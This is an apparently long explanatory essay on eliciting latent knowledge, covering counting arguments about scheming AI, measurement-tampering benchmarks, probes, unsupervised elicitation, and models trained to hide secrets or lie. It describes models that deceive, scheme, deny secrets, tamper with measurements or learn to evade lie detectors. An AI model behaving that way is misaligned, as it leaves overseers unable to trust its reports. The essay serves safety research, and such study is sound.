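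If pretraining has already given the model both of the features Burns describes, one for the truth and one for what people would say, training only has to connect the reporter to one of them. Any prior preference for the truth feature might then be only a few bits, and a few predictable mistakes in the labels would be enough to outweigh it.

The forum post proposes giving the labels less weight. An ordinary Bayesian update treats a label as certain, while a "soft" update might only double the odds of whatever the label supports. Soft updates alone only delay mimicry, so the post also requires that the total influence of the weak labels stay below some limit, however many there are. For example, if each label counts 1% less than the one before, even an endless supply has the weight of only 100 full labels. If 2% of the labels contain predictable mistakes, the simulator's advantage levels off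 at about 14 bits, so a 20-bit preference for the translator would survive.

The limit also restricts what people can teach. In this example, the labels could supply at most about 86 bits of evidence against a reporter that answered at random. The post doesn't claim that the proposal gives extra hope for questions beyond human ability, and it describes its formal details as rushed.

### The dispute over counting arguments

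The most developed argument for predicting what a model learns by counting solutions is about models that scheme to gain power. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a "counting argument" for expecting such models. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well to further that goal. There are therefore "more" schemers that get high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select one.

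Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas one that has only memorised its training data can do anything on other inputs. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that memorise, so we should expect SGD to select one of them.

They work this out for networks that other researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 problems, which leaves about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions that answer all of them correctly. The trained networks generalised, even though the share of these functions that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

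Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced memorising networks by rewarding them for doing badly on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many had parameters close to those of networks trained with ordinary SGD, yet ordinary SGD still produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A six-sided die has six faces, but one could also list the angles at which it might come to rest, and then the principle would predict that dice often balance on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, gives a mathematical example known as Bertrand's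 paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

- 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle,
- 1/2 if one picks a random point along a random radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius,
- 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

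All three calculations are correct. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose one, and the same is true of "a random reporter that fits the labels".

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. Because a model could end up a schemer in many ways, the argument goes, scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is some reason training wouldn't select it. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith imagines that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. By the same reasoning, they would have guessed that Bob spent his afternoon at one of the city's thousand cinemas, when he actually went to one of its hundred golf courses. Carlsmith doubts that this mistake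 should change the guess about dinner much.

That seems right for someone who knows nothing about Bob. But researchers know something about which models SGD tends to produce, and Carlsmith agrees that such knowledge can quickly outweigh a guess based on counting. He estimates about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, aware of its situation and trained by standard methods to pursue goals in the real world, would behave well largely in order to gain power for AIs. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Both sides accept that many schemers would fit the training data, so their disagreement comes mostly from different views of inductive bias.

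Belrose and Pope's parody refutes any argument that relies only on counting functions. It is weaker evidence that training would produce an honest reporter. Researchers know that SGD doesn't produce memorising networks because such networks would do badly on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. The human simulator does well on those questions, so good test scores don't rule it out.

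### Counting functions and counting parameter settings

Several critics of the parody answered that it should count parameter settings rather than functions, because training chooses settings and many different settings compute the same function. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, drawing on a reply by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, explains that a simple function needs only some of the available bits, and the rest can take any value. As a result, many more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one.

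Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of parameters. One function captures the pattern in the data and fixes 300 of the bits. Another 2⁵⁰⁰ functions memorise the data instead, and each fixes 900 bits.

| | Functions | Settings for each function | Total settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures the pattern | 1 | 2⁷⁰⁰ | 2⁷⁰⁰ |
| Memorises the data | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁶⁰⁰ |

Functions that memorise outnumber the pattern by 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, but the parameter settings that produce the pattern outnumber those that memorise by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. We can therefore infer very little from the number of alternatives until we know how much of the parameter space each one occupies.

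Weighting possibilities by simplicity lets counting arguments avoid the absurd conclusion about memorising, but it makes them a form of argument about simplicity. In the comments on the essay, a sceptic asked what counting still adds once everything is weighted this way. He gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. His opponent replied that everyone works out likelihoods by multiplying a number of outcomes by their probability, and that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the weight still fell on outcomes people wouldn't want.

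If the two reporters are weighted by their number of settings, the result depends on which one is simpler. If the human simulator fixes 300 bits and the direct translator fixes 400, the simulator has 2¹⁰⁰ times as many settings, and swapping the numbers reverses the result. ARC's stories about complexity penalties include predictors for which the simulator is simpler and others for which the translator is simpler.

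The comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* repeat this exchange with a biological example. One commenter argues that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space one might sample from. The post's author answers that only a tiny share of all possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but selection doesn't find it very hard to produce them. The author thinks counting provides some evidence, which is weaker the less the counted space reflects how people actually train models.

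### Whether training samples by volume

Even a correct count of parameter settings would predict the outcome of training only if SGD tended to find solutions in proportion to their volume, the amount of parameter space they occupy. According to the volume hypothesis, SGD finds networks that generalise well mainly because they occupy far more of this space than other networks that fit the training data.

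*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew parameters at random until they found networks that fit every training example, and these networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of the parameter space that fits the training data reaches each level of performance on new data. In many cases, most of that space contained networks that did about as well as those trained by SGD, or better.

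The tests used very different amounts of data. Random guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows, so Peleg and Hein used at most 32. Pakman and colleagues used intermediate amounts, with 30, 300 or 600 small images of handwritten digits or clothes.

To make the counting manageable, they used networks in which every parameter is either +1 or −1. Even the smallest has 75,958 parameters and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, too many to check one by one, so they used a program that walks randomly through the settings. At each step, it tries flipping a few parameters and computes the new network's accuracy on training and test images. It keeps a score for each combination of the two accuracies, raises that score at every visit, and is less likely to accept a move to a combination it has visited often. It adjusts the scores until it visits all the combinations about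 equally often. The final scores then show roughly how many settings belong to each combination.

SGD's advantage over a random choice among the networks that fit generally shrank as the number of training images grew. So the optimiser's biases seem to matter most when data are scarce, with volume explaining more of the result as data increase. This reconciles the earlier tests, at least for small networks trained on up to 600 images. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which also studies how volume relates to the amount of data, similarly holds that volume can explain much of generalisation, though gradient descent is known to add its own biases.

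Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume around one trained network at a time. Starting from the network's parameters, they move in random directions and record how far they can go before its behaviour changes noticeably. They found that networks that memorised their data and generalised badly had smaller volumes. They think real training probably does not sample solutions exactly as Bayes' rule would. They prefer the weaker claim that training samples roughly fairly between separate regions of low loss but not within each one.

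Researchers could in principle use this method to compare a translator and a simulator on a task where they know the truth. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. The 141 bits from the example of 20 wrong labels would be less than one part in eight million of that, and the method can still underestimate volumes. A reporter could be much smaller than a whole language model, but the estimates would still have to be extremely precise to show which of two reporters training favours.

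Pakman and colleagues raise a deeper problem with volume as an explanation, which is that whether a network "generalises well" depends on the test data as well as on the network and its training data. They think a bias towards simple functions is better defined, and that good solutions have large volumes because of it. The dependence on test data matters for reporters, because the direct translator and the human simulator both generalise well if the test includes only questions that people can check.

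### When the simpler solution is the wrong one

Researchers have often seen machine-learning models with equally good scores behave differently once conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training and test data don't determine how the model will behave in the new conditions. The usual concern is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data.

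A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and it kept doing so when they moved the coin. "Go right" and "get the coin" had fitted the training data equally well, and the bias of training favoured the wrong one.

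Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. The commenter finds this encouraging, because a huge number of strange strategies would also have fitted the new levels and training produced none of them. For ELK, the result is encouraging about strange reporters but much less so about the human simulator. Langosco and colleagues could supply levels that separated the two strategies because they could see where the coin was. To separate the human simulator from the truthful reporter in the same way, people would need labelled cases of tampering that no human can detect.

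The case also shows that deep learning's good record comes partly from inductive bias and partly from people who noticed that a model had learned the wrong thing and changed the data.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which a preference for simple functions does harm. Earlier work had traced much of this preference to the activation function, the fixed rule that each unit in a network applies to its input. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For each task, Teney and colleagues used an outer round of training to find the activation function that gave the best results on new data, and compared the resulting networks with ordinary ones. They measured the complexity of a network's function by moving in a straight line from one training input to another and adding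 up how much the output rose and fell.

On standard image classification, the learned activation functions helped very little, and some came out almost the same as ones engineers already use. Networks with learned functions did clearly better at regression on the same images, for example when giving the value of a handwritten digit as a number, and their functions were more complex. On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks were generally worse than decision trees, an older method, and the learned functions closed the gap. In cases of shortcut learning, different activation functions led networks to rely on different features of the images.

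The preference for simplicity therefore suits only some tasks, and engineers can change it. Teney and colleagues expected it to do harm where a small change in the input should change the answer abruptly, as in tables where the answer differs sharply from one day of the week to the next.

Undetectable tampering may be a task of this kind. Two plans for the SmartVault might differ only in one memory access that corrupts the camera. That difference changes the right answer from "yes" to "no", but the human simulator answers "yes" to both. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions that change little, which makes scheming less likely because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. By the same reasoning, this tendency favours the human simulator if one looks only at plans and footage.

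But the reporter reads the predictor's internal state, not just the plans and footage, and that state may represent the two plans quite differently if the predictor models the tampering. In that case, the direct translator could be a simple, smooth function of that state, and the simulator would need extra computation to discard the difference. Researchers can check how real models represent such pairs of cases, but only where they know which of the two involves tampering.

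## What tests find when the truth and the supervisor's belief differ

To tell whether training has produced a direct translator or a human simulator, an experimenter needs questions on which the two disagree, along with the right answers. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, these were the questions the supervisor got wrong. Other researchers have created the disagreement deliberately, by tampering with the evidence, adding a misleading opinion to the text, or training a model to give answers that contradict its knowledge.

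Many of these tests score reporters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect reporter has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. A reporter below 0.5 tends to score false cases higher than true ones.

### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the SmartVault into short Python programs in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In each program, the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. Code belonging to a robber and a protector changes the list. Three measurements then check whether something in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. The code can fake any of these, for example by leaving a hard rock behind or by changing how the vault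 prints.

In 5,000 trusted programs, the measurements always match the truth. In 10,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive, but the diamond is gone in 2,000 of those. The methods can train on the measurements but not on the truth. A reporter that reports whether the diamond is there and one that predicts the measurements both fit the trusted programs perfectly, so the measurements play the role of ARC's human viewer. The final score is computed only on programs where all three measurements are positive. A reporter that only predicted the measurements would have no basis for ranking one of these programs above another, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

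The simplest approach is to train on the trusted programs and hope that the model learns to look for the diamond. Roger and colleagues compared this with methods that first train the model to predict all the measurements, including the faked ones, and then add a linear probe. One probe learns from untrusted programs whose measurements contradict each other, since a contradiction suggests that something interfered with at least one measurement. Another learns to tell trusted positive programs from untrusted ones, in the hope that faked results look stranger than real ones. A third method erases the direction in the model's internal state that shows whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted programs. If the probe still succeeds, it must be using something else, which might be the truth.

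Four methods beat the simple approaches on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these methods performed close to a model trained on the truth, and in another that they came nowhere near it, so the size of the gap is unclear.

For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must make a certain profit by a deadline and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. The three probing methods did better than the simple approaches but much worse than the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. When the researchers trained a probe on the trusted stories alone, its AUROC was significantly below 0.5, so it tended to score faked profits above real ones. On a dataset of functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong, no method closed much of the gap between the simple approaches and the ceiling. The model was poor at predicting the test results on this dataset,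 so it may not have understood the functions well enough.

This is evidence against the hope that a reporter trained on clear cases will find the truth without further help. More encouragingly, a model trained only to predict measurements often contained usable signs of tampering. But the probe that looks for contradictions needs examples in which tampering partly failed, and a vault AI that fooled every sensor on every attempt would provide none. The models were also small; the one for the diamond programs had 350 million parameters.

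### Right answers for Alice and wrong answers for Bob

A model can also work out the right answer while giving a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the question contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems, the mistake is to accept sums whose first digit is one too high. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the mistake is to judge by whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". Training each of eight base models on each of 12 tasks produced 96 quirky models.

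Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The training data are ambiguous in the same way as ARC's, because the model's output for Alice is the correct answer. Probes in the middle layers mostly predicted the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on the truth.

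In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the best kind of probe, so

PGR = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% with unrounded figures.

Because later layers are less reliable, researchers have to choose which layer to probe without checking the probe's answers on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at the best layer. This rule uses only questions that people can label.

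They also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has hoped to use in the SmartVault. Their detector learned how probes across all layers respond to Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual responses. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's questions.

The truth was probably easier to find in these models than it would be in the SmartVault's predictor. Training rewarded every quirky model for correct answers to Alice, so it favored keeping the computation that produced them. Bob's mistakes came from small changes to a model that could often answer correctly already. When training could change all of the parameters, the average PGR across probing methods fell only slightly, from 56% to 53%. Varied wording had a larger effect, lowering the average for one model from 63% to 41%.

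Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't switch to reporting the model's output when applied to Alice's questions, so a probe seems to keep reporting the kind of answer used as its training labels.

### Easy labels and hard questions

ARC's simplest proposal depends on easy-to-hard generalization, which Peter Hase and colleagues studied in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). Mallen and colleagues found some of this generalization in their quirky models, where limiting the training data to Alice's easy questions made probes only slightly worse on her hard ones.

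In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested generalization between much less similar tasks. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Another method reached 0.75 on the smaller model when half of its training examples were malicious.

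A simulator of a skilled person would answer many hard questions correctly, so success on hard questions doesn't necessarily distinguish it from a model that reports the truth. A test can tell them apart only where the person being simulated would be confidently wrong, as with a diamond that looks safe on camera but isn't.

### Searching for the truth without labels

If labels can teach a model to imitate people, one might try to do without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's internal state for each text and gives it a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p for the first text and q for the second, training minimises

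loss = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to both. On ten language datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly.

But a low loss doesn't mean the probe has found the truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Suppose a film review is positive, but a character called Alice thinks it is negative. For the texts ending in "positive" and "negative", a probe that reports the truth gives p = 1 and q = 0, for a loss of (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0. A probe that reports Alice's opinion gives p = 0 and q = 1, for a loss of (0 − 0)² + 0² = 0. A probe that reports any other yes-or-no feature of the review could also have zero loss. Inductive bias therefore determines which feature CCS finds, just as it determines what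 a model learns from ARC's labels.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what this bias favours. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review, many probes learned to identify the word, and their accuracy about the review fell to chance. When the researchers added a sentence giving Alice's opinion, the probes identified her opinion.

In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She got every topic right except companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, and the rest mostly gave the true topic. These probes differed only in their random starting values, so the same training method produced something like a direct translator on some runs and something like a simulator of Alice on others.

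Farquhar and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the result of the experiment with Alice's stated opinion. The probe may detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text, rather than represent her beliefs. In either case, the probe did not track the review even though the model represented its meaning, since an ordinary probe trained on correct labels did well in all of their experiments.

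Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many more truth-like features than the handful Burns hoped for. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

CCS had mixed results on the quirky models. It rarely followed a model's output in place of the truth, but its average PGR on Bob's hard questions was 54% when it was trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it was trained on all the questions. Adding questions nobody can label made it much worse, though the ability to use them is the main attraction of an unsupervised method.

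### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, require a stronger kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It scores each set by

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions,

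where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search usually starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the others, and corrects any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both marked true. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if it falls, so as not to get stuck. The researchers then use the finished labels to finetune or prompt the model.

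Wen and colleagues compared this with training on correct labels and with CCS:

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 68.0% | – | 53.0% |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

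The last task directly tests what happens when human labels are poor, because people were right only 60% of the time on the test questions. Prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability, while ICM came within a point of the score with correct labels. On the replies task, ICM also beat training on ordinary human labels, which scored 65.5%. This second result is weaker evidence about truth, because the "correct" answers were majority votes of four people.

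The result on common misconceptions is the most interesting for ELK, since a reporter that gave popular answers would do badly. But popular misconceptions are miscellaneous, and they may be hard to predict from one another. The SmartVault viewer's mistake is systematic, so labels based on it would be very coherent, and ICM might well find them.

ICM can only elicit concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM had no way to find this preference in the model, so it did no better than guessing.

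### Prominent distractions

Canavan and colleagues suspected that earlier results looked good partly because the datasets were convenient. They tested several kinds of probe, and a cheaper method that had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. In one test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers marked one of the two at random. How much harm this did depended on the mark:

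| Mark on one of the solutions | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Falls by over 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The researchers think a character's agreement did the most harm because it is the most prominent of the three to the model. They found a similar pattern in political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one that combined many probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

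In practice, nearly all the recorded computer commands a company could use for training would be safe. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75 at detecting malicious commands.

The methods were also overconfident. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics. This makes it harder to use confidence to identify the model's own beliefs, as Burns suggested doing, because a method can give a confident answer when the model has nothing definite to report.

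They also tried combining unsupervised methods with labels for easy questions, and adding up the answers of many probes. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably. They didn't test finetuning with weak labels, so students like the ones OpenAI trained might do better.

### Secrets and trained lies

Other researchers train a model to hide something and then try to recover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. Methods that used only the model's answers could recover the word, as could methods that read its internal state.

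A second paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tested three families of models that had been trained to deny a secret. One family gave replies that suited a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. An AI auditor tried to guess each secret with the help of various techniques. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Direct questions produced the denial that training had rewarded, but this fairly simple change of method revealed the secret. However, these models had to use their secrets in ordinary replies, which gave the secrets many chances to leak.

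*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making models more honest in several settings where models state things they believe to be false. The best techniques were prompts that encourage honesty and finetuning on general examples that discourage deception. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the research, this finetuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Models could also recognise their own lies when asked about them separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

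General honesty training carried over to lies it hadn't specifically covered, but about a third of the answers were still dishonest. Self-recognition worked, which suggests that training the models to lie had changed what they said more than their ability to tell what was true.

Specialised detectors may add little. In some of the cases Anthropic describes in separate work, detectors finetuned to spot lies barely beat models that were only prompted to look for them, and larger prompted models often did better still. These detectors also judge only what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

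Developers might go further and train a model against a lie detector, but the model could learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that this training reduced deception under three conditions: the detector has to catch a high proportion of lies, the model has to learn from answers it didn't generate during that training, and a penalty has to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

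### Whether the models were lying

These tests assume that a model believes one thing and says another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers often haven't established this.

Smith and colleagues take one of their examples from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In this example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but the reply could equally be fiction, in which case nobody is being deceived. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have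 written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to say so under most kinds of questioning. A statement that contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere may therefore be an honest report of a new belief.

It is hard to tell whether a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger knows that the answer is wrong, has learned that the trigger changes which answer is right, or produces the answer without assessing whether it is right. There is some evidence for the quirky models, because probes trained on correct labels could recover the right answer in Bob's contexts nearly as well as in Alice's, so the models at least still contained that information.

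Many other models designed for these tests lack such evidence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say, as lying requires, so earlier results, good or bad, are hard to interpret. They found only limited evidence of the supposed belief in most of the seven families they examined. They built 13 new models whose hidden beliefs appear in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

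This deals with the original problem but has another, which Smith and colleagues raise. A detector might do well on such models by picking up signs of lies that the model has spelled out, but still miss lies that it hasn't spelled out.

Safety researchers did not create all of the test cases. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests because their developer trained them to censor the subject. They occasionally answer correctly, which is reasonable evidence that they have the knowledge. But the developer deliberately suppressed that knowledge, whereas a human simulator could arise from training on labels from people who answered as well as they could.

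### What separates the results

The outcome depended heavily on what was competing with the truth and on how the researchers looked for it.

| Competing with the truth | Result of a simple approach | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | ICM's labels mostly follow the truth | Correct labels, by about one point |
| Bob's mistakes | Probes in the middle layers mostly follow the truth | Showing the probe both possible answers |
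| Faked profits in stories | No better than chance, or worse | Probes that look for signs of tampering |
| Alice's stated opinion | Unsupervised probes report her opinion | Correct labels |
| Political leaning | Most methods follow the leaning | Combining many probes |
| A secret the model denies | The model keeps denying it | Writing the start of its reply |

One difference is whether training required the model to keep the truth readily available. The quirky models needed it for Alice, and the models with secrets needed those secrets to give suitable replies. In the tampering experiments, the model was trained only to predict measurements, so the truth was useful only when it improved the prediction. ARC expects a good predictor to represent tampering because doing so improves its predictions. Roger and colleagues' results suggest that such a representation may exist even when a simply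 trained reporter uses a different one.

The other main difference is how prominent the alternative to the truth was. Verb tense hardly affected the methods, a character's agreement made them considerably worse, and CCS tracked Alice's stated opinion instead of the truth. What a human viewer would conclude is likely to be one of the more prominent alternatives in a model that has learned from people, particularly if people also supply the labels.

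Labels helped most when they were correct on cases where the alternative was wrong. When the text included Alice's opinion, correct labels ruled it out because she disagreed with them on many reviews. The trusted data in the tampering experiments and ARC's thousand correctly labelled cases couldn't rule out the alternative this way.

In all of these tests, the experimenters already had the right answers, or at least a stand-in they accepted as right. They could look inside the Python list for the diamond, and they knew which sums were correct. Without those answers, they could not have told that a probe's output reflected Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method used to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice could fail undetected until the failure became catastrophic.

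## What an average-case result can establish about the worst case

Suppose every reporter trained with some method so far has answered honestly. ARC wants to know whether the method would produce an honest reporter for every plausible predictor, including ones nobody has built. Successful experiments can't prove that it would, because the method might fail in a case nobody tried.

When experimenters generalise from a test, they infer how the reporter will answer other questions and how models they didn't train will behave. Statistics can quantify the uncertainty of the inference about questions if later questions come from the same source as the test questions. It can't do this for the inference about models, because nobody can randomly sample models that don't exist yet.

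### Four ways an experiment can bear on ELK

An experiment can refute a method by producing a failure. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on clear cases, and it scored faked profits above real ones, which shows that training on clear cases doesn't always produce a reporter of the truth. ARC's breaker has to argue that an imagined failure is plausible, but a failure that has happened needs no such argument. The experimenter still has to show that the model knew the right answer. *My research methodology* rejects failure stories that depend on the model being too weak to understand what people want, and the same test should apply to real failures. A method that fails on a small model might still work on a larger one, since OpenAI's larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

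Experiments can also raise or lower the probability that ELK is easy in practice. How much they do so depends on how surprising the result would be if ELK were hard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a method will work on superhuman models. They expect it to succeed in today's experiments with a probability of 90% if it will work later, and 30% if it won't. After a success, the chance that it will work later is

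(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

After a failure, it is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

A method that relies on models being unable to outsmart people might have a 90% chance of succeeding today whether or not it will work later. If we thought it had a 50% chance of working later, a success today should leave that estimate unchanged. The most useful experiments are therefore ones where optimists and pessimists expect different results.

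A third use of experiments is to measure a quantity on which a guarantee depends, such as the disagreement between a student and its supervisor. Some of these measurements are more likely than others to hold for future models. Christiano gives the easy example of a safety argument that needs models to be capable of a certain task, such as modelling some aspect of human preferences. If the models of 2021 could do it, later ones probably can too. The disagreement bound is harder to extend to later models, because its assumption about the student's features has to hold for every new model and every new kind of question.

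Finally, an experiment can show that an imagined failure contradicts how models work, and Christiano considers this enough reason to discard it. He also sometimes adds an explicit assumption that seems necessary for alignment to be possible, and discards failure stories that violate it. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that experiments will reveal facts that make alignment easier.

For example, researchers might find that, among the networks they examine, every one that can forecast the vault's footage has a usable concept of a diamond. That would count heavily against the story of the predictor that has no such concept, but researchers would need an explanation that also applied to networks they hadn't examined. The natural abstractions hypothesis offers one, and confidence that the finding holds for other networks would depend mostly on how good that explanation was. By contrast,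 Christiano rejected the story of a predictor that simulates every atom, including those of its own computer, using an argument that applies to any computer.

### What 3,000 correct answers can rule out

Suppose a reporter answers 3,000 test questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

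(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

The tests can't rule out error rates up to about 0.1%, though the reporter's actual error rate may be much lower, or even zero.

For many purposes that would be excellent. But now let the SmartVault's planner compare 10,000 plans and use the reporter to reject any that lose the diamond. Suppose each plan independently has a 0.1% chance of fooling the reporter. About ten of the plans will fool it, and the chance that none will is

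0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

The planner then chooses whichever plan looks best. *My research methodology* explains that this plan might be one of the ten, because a fiction can look much better than any future the system could really bring about. A real defence against a thief might leave a broken door in view, whereas faked footage can show a spotless room. If the plans that fool the reporter also look best, a reporter that is right 99.9% of the time will almost certainly approve the theft of the diamond.

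More testing helps, but the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of plans:

| Independent plans compared | Chance that at least one fools the reporter, at a 0.1% error rate | Error-free tests needed for 95% confidence that this chance is below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | about 60 |
| 10 | 1% | about 600 |
| 100 | 10% | about 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 58,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | about 580,000 |

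A planner that compared a million plans would need about 58 million error-free tests, and people would need to know the right answer to each one.

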